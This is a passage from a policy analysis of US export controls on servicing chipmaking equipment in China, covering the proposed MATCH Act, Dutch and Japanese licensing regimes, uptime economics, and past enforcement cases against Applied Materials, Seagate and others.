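Suppose a Chinese engineer from ASML's local office replaces a worn seal on a scanner in an advanced fab in Shanghai, working from memory and using a seal from a Chinese supplier. Existing US rules would probably not require a licence for this job. Neither the engineer nor the new seal is American. The scanner itself may be subject to the EAR, but the licence requirements mostly apply when someone exports, reexports or transfers an item, and nobody has moved the scanner or changed its use.

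A replacement laser module built in California stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes. BIS requires a licence to send one to a facility that makes advanced-node chips, even if it only replaces a part in a working machine. ASML has applied for US licences to send items to its own repair subsidiaries in China, so it evidently treats some of its supplies as subject to US rules.

The United States would need the FDP rule or the de minimis rule to control a laser from Gigaphoton. The laser's control electronics contain chips, which BIS presumes were made with American equipment, so the FDP rule could apply if it covered the laser's class and buyer and Japan lost its exemption. Lenses and seals contain no chips, so BIS would have to show that American technology, software or equipment was used to make the part itself. The FDP rule is therefore better suited to a scanner's electronics than to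 its optics, although the optics are harder to replace.

Software and technical data also count as items under the EAR. According to an ASML job advertisement cited by ChinaTalk, the company's field engineers need access to technology controlled under the EAR. BIS could cut off manuals, updates and diagnostic tools, but it couldn't take back what the engineers have already learned. The American Enterprise Institute recommends that, if talks with the Dutch government fail, the US extend the FDP rules to American parts and software used in servicing.

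If the engineer in Shanghai phones a colleague in California who talks him through the repair, the US-person rule could apply to the colleague. The rule covers US citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone physically in the United States. *Prohibited US Person Activities* (2022), a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists what they need a licence to do for a Chinese fab that makes advanced-node chips, including shipping items that are not subject to the EAR, helping others to ship them, and servicing them.

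The US persons rule was meant to fill the gap in controls on items, but it applies only to Americans, so it never covered ASML's Chinese engineers. Rhodium Group points out that BIS can't issue a matching "foreign persons" rule, so it uses the foreign direct product and de minimis rules to get a similar effect.

Congress could go further and regulate servicing directly. The U.S. House of Representatives substitute of April 2026 would require a licence for "all servicing of any applicable item" in a covered fab. Its definition of servicing includes remote help, training, software updates, process adjustments and passing on good maintenance practice. The definition doesn't specify who must be doing the work so, read literally, it would require a US licence even for SMIC's own technicians to clean SMIC's machines.

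Nobody expects SMIC to apply for a licence, but the clause would matter to companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, which depend on American suppliers and customers. It would also be one of the bill's boldest claims of jurisdiction under international law, because a Chinese engineer's work in a Chinese fab has little connection to the United States. A drafter could limit the clause to toolmakers, parts suppliers and their contractors without making it much less effective.

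### Whether General Prohibition Ten covers lawfully exported machines

The substitute directs BIS to consider "clarifying" two existing provisions. General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to sell, move, use or service an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. Section 764.2 lists the acts that count as violations, including acting with such knowledge and causing or aiding someone else's violation.

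General Prohibition Ten applies well to a scanner smuggled into China without a required licence. It bars an ASML engineer who knows the scanner was smuggled from repairing it, whatever the engineer's nationality and wherever the parts come from.

If ASML sold a scanner lawfully in 2019 and its use hasn't changed since, there is no violation for anyone to know about. Stricter rules adopted later don't make the original sale unlawful. Some older Dutch machines may not have been subject to the EAR in the first place.

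The hard cases involve machines that arrived lawfully and were misused later. If a fab bought a scanner to make simple chips and then moved it to an advanced-node line, the change of use could count as an in-country transfer. If the scanner was subject to the EAR and the change needed a licence, General Prohibition Ten would apply from then on. BIS would have to establish what had happened to that machine and show that the repairer knew about it.

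CNAS calls the legal basis for a servicing ban "clear" because advanced Chinese fabs have probably acquired tools in violation of US controls and have made chips for restricted companies such as Huawei. The first reason supports action only against the tools that fabs acquired unlawfully. The second concerns the chips more than the tools that make them. BIS could still argue that an engineer who maintains a scanner, knowing that the fab uses it to supply Huawei unlawfully, is aiding that violation under section 764.2. This is the best argument for applying the existing rules to a lawfully exported machine. But most fabs have many customers, and a court might find the link between a routine repair and an unlawful sale too remote.

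BIS can clarify how it reads these provisions, but it can't turn a lawful sale into an unlawful one. For machines with no past violations, a mandate would need a new licence requirement for servicing.

### The withdrawal of October 2022

The US-person rule was the closest thing to a test of a servicing ban. Within days of its announcement, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam were pulling staff out of the memory maker YMTC or preparing to, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, says that dozens of support staff left and that the suppliers paused upgrades of installed tools.

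ASML told its US employees, including foreigners living in the United States, to stop serving any customer in China while it worked out which fabs the rule covered, eeNews Europe reported. KLA stopped servicing production lines for advanced chips, according to S&P Global. Applied Materials expected the new rules as a whole to cut its sales for the quarter by about $400 million, give or take $150 million. Intel received a one-year authorisation to keep its memory plant in Dalian running.

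These reports give figures for staff and sales but not for the number of wafers YMTC lost. YMTC, which makes 3D NAND memory, was still China's leading NAND producer in 2026, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* included the prediction "No More 3D NAND".

SMIC also kept advancing, and CSIS called its 7 nm chip for Huawei's Mate 60 phone "a legitimate breakthrough". The 2022 withdrawal suggests that Chinese fabs can survive losing American engineers. But SMIC could still get help from ASML and Tokyo Electron, so the withdrawal is much weaker evidence about what would happen to Chinese fabs' scanners without ASML.

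### How uptime affects output

A simple formula shows what poorer servicing could cost a fab:

wafers per month = machines × wafers per hour × hours × uptime ÷ exposures per wafer

Uptime is the share of the month in which a machine is processing wafers. An exposure is one pass of a wafer through the scanner. A hypothetical fab has ten immersion scanners, each processing 250 wafers an hour when running, and each wafer needs 40 immersion exposures. At 70% uptime, the fab can produce 31,500 wafers in a 720-hour month. If breakdowns halve uptime to 35%, it can produce 15,750.

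The American Enterprise Institute reports that most of the immersion scanners China bought in 2024 can process 275 to 330 wafers an hour. It also reports that a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that a fab without EUV must double or quadruple the exposures for the dozen or so most critical layers. The example uses only 40 because simpler scanners can print some of the other layers. The institute estimates that each machine can make at most 2.4 million passes a year, which assumes 275 wafers an hour without stopping. At 70% uptime, the figure would be about 1.7 million.

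The formula measures wafer output, not the output of working chips. A badly maintained scanner may keep running but align layers less accurately, which ruins more chips, especially when the fab has to expose a layer several times. Suppose uptime falls from 70% to 56% and the share of chips that work falls from 40% to 30%. Wafer output then drops by 20%, and the number of working chips by 40%. Rhodium Group says the US is betting that, without foreign servicing, the share of good chips would fall to critically low levels.

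A fab could also limit the damage by stripping two of its ten scanners for parts and keeping the other eight at 70% uptime, which would give 25,200 wafers a month. It could also borrow scanners from lines that make simpler chips. A company that values its advanced chips most will protect those lines first, so a servicing ban across all its fabs could cut the supply of chips for cars and appliances before the supply of chips for AI.

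### How long unserviced tools would last

CNAS expects that China's immersion lithography machines would degrade significantly "in just a year" without ASML's maintenance. ChinaTalk cites unnamed experts who think the machines would stop working within that time. CNAS says they could last 30 years with regular servicing.

These estimates rest on less evidence than their number suggests. CNAS bases its six-month maintenance interval on one expert, and the American Enterprise Institute cites CNAS for its similar figure. A maintenance interval also doesn't show how quickly a machine would fail if less skilled people maintained it.

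In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* said that SMIC's best scanners might be inoperable by 2025 without maintenance and spare parts. Van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government would let ASML's licences for such work on its top immersion models expire at the end of 2024. But CNAS found ASML still servicing machines in China in December 2025, so the forecast about SMIC's scanners was never properly tested.

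ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would halt, mainly because the engineers would stay. If ASML closed its Chinese offices, fabs could hire its former employees at higher pay. In support of this view, the Financial Times found that Chinese fabs have had independent engineers fit wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems to older ASML scanners, using parts from dismantled machines abroad and from grey-market suppliers. This work is more demanding than routine upkeep, and it casts doubt on CNAS's claim that only ASML can provide the specialised maintenance. But ASML was still allowed to do basic maintenance on scanners in China, so these upgrades don't prove that independent engineers could keep a whole fleet running without ASML.

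For Chinese fabs, parts are a bigger problem than labour. Optics are probably the hardest to replace because Zeiss dominates the market and a lens must be nearly perfect. But optics last much longer than lasers, so a shortage might take years to disrupt production, while a shortage of lasers would do so sooner. Beijing RSLaser could supply some lasers, but it is uncertain whether they can match Cymer's in daily production. Wafer stages and their sensors are somewhere in between, since fabs can take them from other machines but have a limited number to strip. Etching and deposition tools are the least vulnerable because Chinese toolmakers are already at or near the level that advanced chips require.

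If a law set a 150-day deadline, fabs could also use that time to stock up on spare lasers and sensors, which take up much less room than spare scanners. A gradual decline over several years, worst in lithography, therefore looks more likely than a general failure within one year. This is very uncertain, because no one has yet had to run a fleet of immersion scanners at 7 nm without any help from the manufacturer.

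### A ban or case-by-case licences

An outright ban on servicing would be easier to follow than a licensing system and would give toolmakers less to argue about, but it would also stop safety work. Etching and deposition machines use toxic and flammable gases, and the laser in a scanner contains fluorine. If a toolmaker discovers a faulty valve, it should be able to warn its customers and replace the valve. The rule could allow work that makes a machine safe or shuts it down, but not work that returns it to production. BIS licences generally last four years and don't require a purchase order, so a toolmaker could get permission for emergency work in advance.

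A second option is to permit repairs but forbid upgrades. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML already works under a limit of this kind, which lets it keep scanners running but not materially improve their performance. The distinction is hard to enforce because repairs can also improve the chips a fab makes. For example, replacing a worn wafer stage with an identical new one restores accuracy that the scanner had lost. And if a scanner could make 7 nm chips when it arrived, restoring it to its original condition is what the United States wants to prevent.

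Fabs that make both advanced and older chips complicate the choice between controlling servicing by facility and controlling it by machine. The existing BIS rule applies by facility, so a replacement part needs a licence if the building makes any advanced-node chips, and may not need one if the seller knows that the building makes only older types. The American Enterprise Institute would instead restrict servicing for any scanner above a technical threshold, whoever owns it. That would stop an unlisted fab from maintaining scanners for advanced work, but it would also affect fabs that use the same models to make car chips. The House substitute combines the two approaches. It would cover all servicing in restricted fabs and also require a licence to service the listed tools anywhere in China, apart from its exception for foreign-owned fabs.

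Removing the engineers would also deprive the United States of information. When a commenter doubted that the government could control how Chinese fabs used their tools after delivery, BIS replied in 2023 that toolmakers typically have staff on site. Those employees may notice when a fab moves a scanner or starts running a new process. But CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) argues that Chinese engineers learn from foreign servicing and use what they learn to build up China's industry.

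The best compromise is probably to deny licences for fabs that make advanced-node chips, except for safety work, and to review applications case by case for ordinary fabs. As a condition of those licences, BIS could require the toolmaker to record each machine's serial number and location, report signs of advanced production, and take worn parts away so that nobody can refurbish them. BIS would also need a deadline for its decisions, because a fab with a broken scanner can't wait a year for permission to have it repaired.

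## Getting allied governments to adopt the same controls

Licence conditions for servicing would work best if the Dutch and Japanese governments imposed them too. ASML and Tokyo Electron already apply to those governments for export licences, and Dutch or Japanese customs officers can stop a shipment at the airport, which American officials can't. The US government has spent years asking both governments to match its rules. They now control many of the same machines, but they still decide who gets a licence, and neither has matched the US restrictions on repair.

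### Dutch licences under European law

Under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, a company needs a licence from its national government to export from the EU any item on a common list of civilian goods that also have military uses. Member states can control further items for reasons of public security. The Dutch government did so in a ministerial regulation that took effect on 1 September 2023. The regulation covered ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion scanners, some deposition machines, and related software and technology. The government added the older NXT:1970i and 1980i in September 2024, and certain measuring and inspection tools in April 2025. In November 2025 an update of the common list brought several types of chipmaking tool under control in every member state.

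In a written answer to parliament of 12 May 2026 (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma 2026, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*), the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, explained how his government judges licence applications. He wrote that under the EU regulation, Dutch controls don't single out countries, officials assess each application on its merits, and export control is not an export ban. He called this approach "surgical" and said national security considerations were decisive.

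Dutch case-by-case licensing formally conflicts with a presumption of denial for all of China, but it has kept every EUV machine from being shipped there. If the Dutch government wants to, it can therefore achieve the same result as the American rule without adopting it.

Components specially designed for a listed machine generally need a licence, and so does controlled software, even if ASML sends it over the internet. But the EU regulation requires a licence for technical assistance, including repairs, mainly when the work could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. It applies to people and companies based in the EU, so it normally doesn't cover a Chinese engineer who works for ASML's Chinese subsidiary. The Dutch government would probably need a new legal power, as well as a longer control list, to match the MATCH Act on servicing.

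### Japan's 23 types of machine

Japan licenses exports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) keeps the detailed list and decides on applications. In July 2023 it added 23 types of chipmaking equipment: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. When METI announced the change, Taipei Times (2023) reported that about ten Japanese companies would need licences and that the range of equipment was broader than expected.

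The Japanese rules don't name China as a target either. They let exporters use a simplified bulk licence for 42 friendly countries and regions, while a sale to China needs an individual licence. METI examines who will use the machine and for what, and its published rules contain no general presumption of denial for Chinese buyers.

Japan can also require a licence to export technology for using a listed machine, and "use" includes installation, maintenance and repair. A Tokyo Electron specialist who sends a controlled repair procedure from Japan to China may therefore need a licence, but an engineer in China who already knows the procedure and has the parts usually does not.

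Hamamoto, who writes about export controls for the Japanese technology company TIMEWELL, counts four rounds of tightening in Japan's semiconductor controls, starting with the 2023 list. Controls on other critical and emerging technologies followed in May 2025. In October 2025 METI overhauled its supplementary controls, which can apply to goods that aren't on the list, and a rule on equipment containing a type of reprogrammable chip took effect in February 2026. By 6 November 2026 he had found no newly adopted amendment to any of them, so seven months of pressure from the MATCH Act had not yet produced a new Japanese rule.

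### German optics and South Korean tools

Germany applies the same EU regulation as the Netherlands and can also add national controls, but its role is limited because the lenses Zeiss sends to ASML's factory in Veldhoven stay inside the EU and normally need no export licence. They later leave the EU as part of a scanner with a Dutch licence. German officials would matter much more if Zeiss sent replacement optics straight to China, or if a Chinese toolmaker tried to buy them. A deal on finished scanners therefore depends mostly on the Dutch government, but Germany would have to agree to any deal on components.

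South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires licences to export "strategic items". Korean toolmakers such as SEMES and Wonik IPS are smaller than the American, Dutch and Japanese leaders, but their cleaning, deposition and etching machines could replace some restricted ones. Seoul also wants to protect Samsung's and SK Hynix's fabs in China. An exemption for those fabs gives it a reason to cooperate that doesn't apply to the Netherlands, which has no large chipmaker in China.

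### From the 2023 understanding to the 2024 exemption

At the end of January 2023, news outlets reported that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking tools to China. The governments published no text, so each could present its measures as a national decision, but outsiders could not check what they had promised. Two weeks later, a journalist asked Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, how the deal would affect an industry that had made 33% of its overseas sales in China in fiscal 2021, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023).

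Both allies then wrote their own rules after months of American lobbying. The Taipei Times described them as trying to find a middle road between the two superpowers.

The older immersion scanners were still a problem. The Dutch government added them to its export control list in September 2024, so the BIS rule of October 2023 stopped applying to Dutch exports of them and licensing decisions returned from Washington to the Dutch government. It kept its discretion over licences and continued to let most Chinese fabs buy the scanners.

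In July 2024 the United States threatened to extend the foreign direct product (FDP) rule to more allied tools. Japan and the Netherlands pushed back, according to TIMEWELL's *Semiconductors and the US-Japan Standoff* (2026), and the December 2024 rules exempted both countries. The exemption had a basic flaw as a way to change Dutch and Japanese behaviour because it didn't depend on matching controls. Washington gave up its main means of pressure and received no public commitment in return.

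### The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act

The bill reopened the argument in April 2026. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Dutch prime minister, foreign minister and trade minister raised it during the royal couple's visit to the United States that spring. In June he met the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and members of Congress, as van Gerven (2026) reported in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*.

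In his second written answer to parliament, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (15 June 2026), Sjoerdsma said that the Netherlands shared its partners' general concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, but that every country was responsible for its own export laws. He noted that European law offers several ways to soften the effect of other countries' extraterritorial rules, but declined to speculate about using any of them against the United States. His answer was much milder than the allied response to the 1982 pipeline sanctions, when France ordered a company to defy Washington.

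In June the Dutch government also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI and includes Japan and South Korea. It hoped this would convince Congress that it was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions, according to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten was still confident of a compromise in September, according to *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (The Hague Insider, 2026). Sjoerdsma described good progress in the talks as late as November.

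Then a scandal over Nvidia's AI chips reaching China strengthened support for the bill in Congress, and the Dutch position hardened. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 26 November, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went much too far and that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its laws (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet over Match Act*, 2026).

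The Dutch parliament passed a motion by a broad majority asking Congress not to adopt the MATCH Act "in this form", then took the unusual step of writing directly to American lawmakers. In the letter, the parliamentarians warned that the bill would replace partnership with coercion (Nieuws.nl, *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS om ASML te ontzien*, 2026). They also argued that it could damage the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

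On 4 December Jetten announced that the cabinet would send its own letter to Congress, and said that several European countries wanted to act together with the Netherlands (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026). ABC News reported that he also promised to look for "a common solution".

Sjoerdsma was firmer before his trip to Washington, where he planned to meet US officials and lawmakers on 9 and 10 December. "The Netherlands cannot accept this law coming into effect," he said, as quoted by Darroch. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had suggested that the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). But the text had already appeared in both drafts of the defence bill the day before Sjoerdsma's meetings began.

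The European Commission agrees with the Dutch about how allies should set export restrictions. Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said in early December that allies should settle them through consultation rather than impose them unilaterally, IO+ reported. The Commission has not said publicly which controls on China it would accept after consultation, and member states would make most of those decisions.

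Japan has been much quieter and does not appear to have published a position on the bill, although the bill could affect Tokyo Electron, Canon and Nikon. Possible reasons are that Japan's countrywide list is already close to the American one and that Japan relies on the United States for defence. Its silence does not necessarily mean agreement, since Japan also resisted the American threat of 2024, largely in private.

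### What each method has achieved

| Method | Where Washington has used it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion** | Talks with The Hague and Tokyo in 2022 and 2023 | Both governments adopted national licence rules in 2023, with gaps on older scanners and repair |
| **Incentives** | Membership of Pax Silica, 2026 | The Netherlands joined, but Congress went ahead with the bill |
| **Exemption in return for equivalent rules** | Older immersion scanners, October 2023 | The Netherlands listed the scanners within a year but still let most Chinese fabs buy them |
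| **Deadline backed by US jurisdiction** | MATCH Act, still awaiting a vote on 9 December 2026 | More talks and open Dutch opposition |
| **Immediate imposition** | FDP rules for South Korea, Singapore and others outside the exemption, December 2024 | US licence requirements applied within weeks; any effect on those countries' own laws is unclear |

These cases don't clearly show how well each method works on its own. The talks of 2022 and 2023 took place after Washington had imposed its own controls and shown that it would act alone, so persuasion alone didn't produce the Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023. The United States has hardly tried direct incentives, and has offered few visible rewards beyond exemptions from its own rules. It could, for example, promise that American toolmakers would not take over any sale that an ally had refused. It would give up little by doing so if it already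 planned to refuse the same sales.

Imposing the US rule immediately is the fastest method and gives Chinese fabs the least time to stockpile. But the ally would have no reason to negotiate before the rule applied. If Washington wanted the Dutch to adopt their own rule, it would have to offer to withdraw the US rule once the Dutch one was in place.

### Whether a credible threat would produce agreement

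Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that years of talks have left the gap open and that only a credible threat will close it. The sales record supports the first claim, since ASML and Tokyo Electron together sold far more to restricted Chinese companies in 2024 than in 2022, while their governments were negotiating with Washington. Allies also could not wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement to adopt common rules, because it decides by consensus and Russia, as a member, can block them.

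The best evidence that an ally may prefer to license tools itself is the Dutch government's decision in 2024 to list older scanners rather than let BIS license them. That decision gave the Dutch government the power to choose which Chinese fabs could buy the scanners. The MATCH Act would leave an ally much less of that power, because its licensing decisions would also have to match those of the US. A government that expects the same outcome either way might prefer to let Washington impose the rule, so that ASML and Beijing blame Washington instead.

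China has given the Netherlands a reason to adopt its own version of the controls. In a June answer, Sjoerdsma described a Chinese decree that allows countermeasures against foreign extraterritorial laws, including a list of foreign organisations that help to carry them out. ASML would probably be less exposed to that decree if it were obeying a Dutch law. The Dutch government could therefore oppose the bill until it passed and then write its own version to protect the company.

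Events since April have not settled the matter. Dutch ministers came to Washington repeatedly because of the bill, which suggests they took the threat seriously, but by early December their government had not publicly offered to match the American rules on servicing. However, a government that still hopes to defeat the bill has good reason to hold back its best offer, so its behaviour before a vote is a poor guide to what it would do with 150 days left.

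Opponents argue that compelling allies damages the cooperation that controls depend on. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) summarises the Dutch view that export controls work best when several countries adopt them voluntarily, and warns that an ultimatum could weaken trust in Wassenaar. The argument is more convincing about detecting violations than about Wassenaar, which was already deadlocked. The Dutch government holds ASML's licence applications, buyers' statements about how they will use the machines, and the customs records. BIS can't search a Dutch office or question Dutch customs staff without permission. If the Dutch government answered requests slowly or shared only what a treaty required, BIS would have to rely on what ASML chose to report.

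It is uncertain how much cooperation the United States would lose. The Dutch government says that it controls these machines for its own security, and it would still have that reason after the bill passed, so it seems unlikely to start letting smuggled scanners through in retaliation. The United States is more likely to lose early warnings about suspicious orders, and flexibility in cases the rules don't cover.

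Allies' opinion of the bill also depends on what Washington itself sells to China. IO+ reports that two members of the European Parliament, Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, think selective enforcement could erode European trust, because Nvidia can still sell some advanced AI chips in China. The defence bill would partly address this concern through another measure, the AI Overwatch Act, which Stan describes as making the Commerce Department refuse licences for the most powerful AI chips to companies in China. If Congress dropped that measure and kept the MATCH Act, Dutch ministers would have a much better argument against adopting the same controls.

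### Whether allies could meet the deadline

After the reported deal of January 2023, Japan needed about six months to put its rules into force and the Netherlands about seven, even though both had already agreed in principle. The December text of the MATCH Act allows about five months, and part of that could pass before US agencies have settled the list.

Allied governments can sometimes add controls quickly under existing law. The Dutch rule on older scanners took effect in September 2024, one day after the government announced it, because a minister could add them to an existing regulation. A willing government could therefore realistically add machines to a list within 150 days. Creating a new licence requirement for repair work by foreign subsidiaries is much harder, especially if it needs an act of parliament or a change to EU law.

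A drafter could set separate deadlines for controls on sales and servicing. Allies might get 150 days to list the machines and adopt a licensing policy for them, and a year to cover servicing. In the meantime they would have to restrict spare parts and software, because Chinese fabs would otherwise use the extra months to stockpile them.

### Judging "the same practical effect"

The standard in the April versions of the bill could let the Netherlands keep its case-by-case system and Japan keep its list of 23 types of machine. It also makes it hard for US officials to compare countries' controls, because two governments can block the same sales using different lists, or approve very different sales using identical lists.

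A reasonable first step is to match machines by what they can do. American, Dutch and Japanese classes don't line up exactly, so officials would have to take each model that a toolmaker sells and check whether it needs a licence in every supplier country. They could then estimate how many machines would still reach restricted fabs:

machines delivered = orders outside the list + (orders on the list × share approved)

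Suppose restricted fabs want 100 machines a year from each of two allies. The first ally requires licences for 90 of them and approves one in 30 of those orders, so the fabs get three licensed machines and 10 that need no licence, for a total of 13. The second ally has copied the American list in full, so all 100 orders need a licence, but it approves 40% of them and the fabs get 40 machines. If the United States would have approved five, the first ally is much closer to the American result, despite its shorter list.

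Approval rates alone can mislead because toolmakers stop applying when they expect a refusal. In the first country, they might submit only four of the 90 orders and win approval for three. The approval rate would then be 75%, but the number of machines delivered wouldn't have changed. Officials should therefore count deliveries, and look at refusals and withdrawn orders to understand the count.

The type of machine also matters. If the ten uncontrolled machines are cleaning tools that a Chinese company also makes, they add little to what the fabs could get anyway, but if they are immersion scanners, the ally has failed the test regardless of its average. A sensible standard would set a separate limit for each group of tools and allow almost no deliveries of those that China can't replace.

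Servicing is harder to track, because a repair by local staff may leave no customs record. An ally could report the licences it issues for parts, software and remote support, and require its toolmakers to report visits to restricted fabs. Without such reports, US officials couldn't tell whether the ally's toolmakers were still maintaining old scanners after they had stopped selling new ones.

US agencies would have to get most of this information from the allied governments, whose licence files contain commercial secrets. Sjoerdsma has refused to give even his own parliament details of talks with other countries, citing diplomatic confidentiality. The two sides would have to agree before the deadline on what to exchange, for example the number of machines delivered each quarter by machine type and kind of buyer. An ally that felt coerced could adopt strict controls and then withhold the figures.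 Washington would then have to choose between trusting that government and imposing its own rules on a country that might already be complying.

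## Making a foreign company comply

If the United States imposed its own rules on Dutch or Japanese exports, it would need companies outside its territory to follow them. American officials can warn a foreign company, decide its licence applications and investigate it afterwards, but the strongest pressure they can apply is to cut it off from American suppliers.

### From the first letter to the shipment

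BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which names the goods and buyers concerned. Applied Materials received one about SMIC on 25 September 2020, almost three months before BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. The company's trade staff told its senior executives about the letter the same day.

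The U.S. House of Representatives substitute of 20 April 2026 would greatly expand the use of these letters. When the United States extended its controls to allied exports, BIS would have to write to the chief executive of every company that makes the listed machines or components in an allied supplier country. The letter would describe the controls, the company's obligations and the penalties. Toolmakers in China would also receive one, though they would have little reason to comply.

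BIS doesn't need to send a letter before fining a company that misunderstood the rules. But a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation, and a chief executive who had received the letter would find it hard to plead ignorance. The substitute has BIS send the letters only when the controls begin. Sending a draft list of machines on day 90, when the agencies finish their first review, would give companies time to check their orders.

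A toolmaker that still wants to make a sale applies for a licence. BIS normally shares the application with the Defense, State and Energy departments, which have 30 days to give their views. If the agencies disagree, the case goes up through a series of committees. The regulations call for a decision, or a referral to the President, within 90 days, not counting time BIS spends waiting for information from the applicant or assurances from another government. ASML's applications from 2023 and 2024 were still undecided when the House Select Committee examined them.

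A mandate would add applications from Dutch and Japanese companies to BIS's licensing queue. BIS has several hundred employees for all the exports it regulates, and Applied Materials alone has applied for more than 1,100 licences. Officials could refuse most tool sales quickly under a policy of denial, but applications to repair tools at ordinary fabs would take much more work if BIS judged them case by case.

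Delays also tempt companies to look for ways around the rules. In late 2020, Applied Materials sought a licence to keep supplying SMIC, and by January 2021 it had received no answer. One of its managing directors wrote that competitors were telling SMIC "that they can deliver now". The company went ahead with a plan to finish the machines in South Korea, where it thought it would not need a licence. Congress could make such delays visible by requiring BIS to publish every quarter how many applications are pending and how long each has been waiting.

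The first check on a shipment is usually the seller's own software. Applied Materials' system automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block whenever an order passed their checklist, which applied the wrong legal test. For a scanner leaving the Netherlands, Dutch customs officers would look for a Dutch licence and might have no power to demand an American one. US customs officers would see only the American parts shipped to ASML in Veldhoven.

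### Fines and the loss of American supplies

The maximum civil fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million per violation and 20 years in prison. The $374,474 figure dates from January 2025. It normally rises each year with inflation, but a government shutdown left a gap in the price data, so the 2025 amount stayed in force for 2026, as Baker McKenzie explains.

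Whether a fine deters a sale depends on the profit and the chance of getting caught:

a sale pays if profit > chance of getting caught × fine

Suppose a company would make €20 million on a €60 million scanner. The maximum fine is €120 million, twice the price, so the sale is profitable on average only if the chance of getting caught is below one in six. But BIS often settles for less than the maximum. BIS (2023) reports that its fine on the disk-drive maker Seagate was more than twice the estimated profit. If the fine on the scanner were twice the profit, or €40 million, the sale would be profitable on average at any chance below one in two. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports that a BIS official named Peters considers even the present maximum too low.

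A denial order can hurt a company far more than a fine. It bars the company from any transaction involving goods, software or technology exported from the United States under the EAR. It also binds everyone else, so under the terms BIS set for Applied Materials, nobody could send the company an item subject to the EAR, buy exported American items from it, or service such items in its possession. BIS could extend the order to related companies.

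An order like this would stop shipments from ASML's plants in California, which make light sources for its DUV and EUV machines. ASML would also lose American parts and software from outside suppliers. If an American fab sent controlled technical data to ASML's engineers in the Netherlands, the fab would be exporting to a denied company, so repairs in Arizona could also become difficult. Tokyo Electron develops or builds some equipment in Minnesota and New York, and it also sells to American chipmakers. But it has no single American subsidiary as important to its products as ASML's light-source business, so it might be able to replace more of what it lost.

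The same dependence helps BIS collect fines from foreign companies. The agency can make payment a condition of keeping or obtaining any export licence, as it did with the German engineering company Exyte. A foreign company that refused to pay might avoid debt collection at home but lose the licences it needs for American parts.

### What the past cases prove

| Company | Conduct | Legal theory | Result |
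|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan | Stopped taking Huawei's orders in May 2020 and shipping to it in September | FDP rule, because of US equipment in its fabs | No penalty for these sales |
| Seagate, United States | Sold 7.4 million disk drives worth $1.1 billion in deals involving Huawei, 2020–21 | FDP rule, because of US-designed equipment in its plants | $300 million, or 27% of sales |
| Applied Materials, United States | Shipped or tried to ship $126 million of equipment to SMIC through South Korea, 2020–22 | The equipment was still of US origin | $252.5 million, or 200% of sales |
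| Exyte, Germany | Its Chinese unit arranged deliveries of $2.85 million of parts to SMIC, 2021–22 | Transfer inside China of items subject to the EAR | $1.5 million, or 53% of sales |
| Bosch, Germany | Sold $72 million of sensor products to Huawei, 2020–24 | FDP rule, because of equipment used to make the products | About $36 million, or 50% of sales |

A foreign company may comply without being fined, as TSMC did. In May 2020 the United States extended its controls to chips that foreign companies made for Huawei with American equipment. Companies needed a licence for new orders from 15 May and had until 14 September to ship existing ones. According to Caixin Global (2020), TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors in July that the company had taken no new orders from Huawei since 15 May. TSMC later confirmed in its annual report that it had stopped shipping to Huawei.

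TSMC could give up Huawei because demand from other customers was strong. Its quarterly profit had just risen 81% from a year earlier. A toolmaker might find it harder to give up Chinese buyers, who provide much of the industry's revenue. The MATCH Act would block only some of those sales, but the Dutch government opposes it, so ASML would face more pressure at home.

Seagate, by contrast, continued to sell disk drives to Huawei, although its two competitors publicly stopped. Its finance chief said in September 2020 that he saw no particular restriction. The company thought the rule covered only the last stage of manufacturing. BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters* instead counted any listed equipment involved in production, including a laser system that inspected the disks for defects. In January 2021 a supplier warned Seagate that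 the supplier's machines could trigger the rule, but Seagate kept selling for another eight months.

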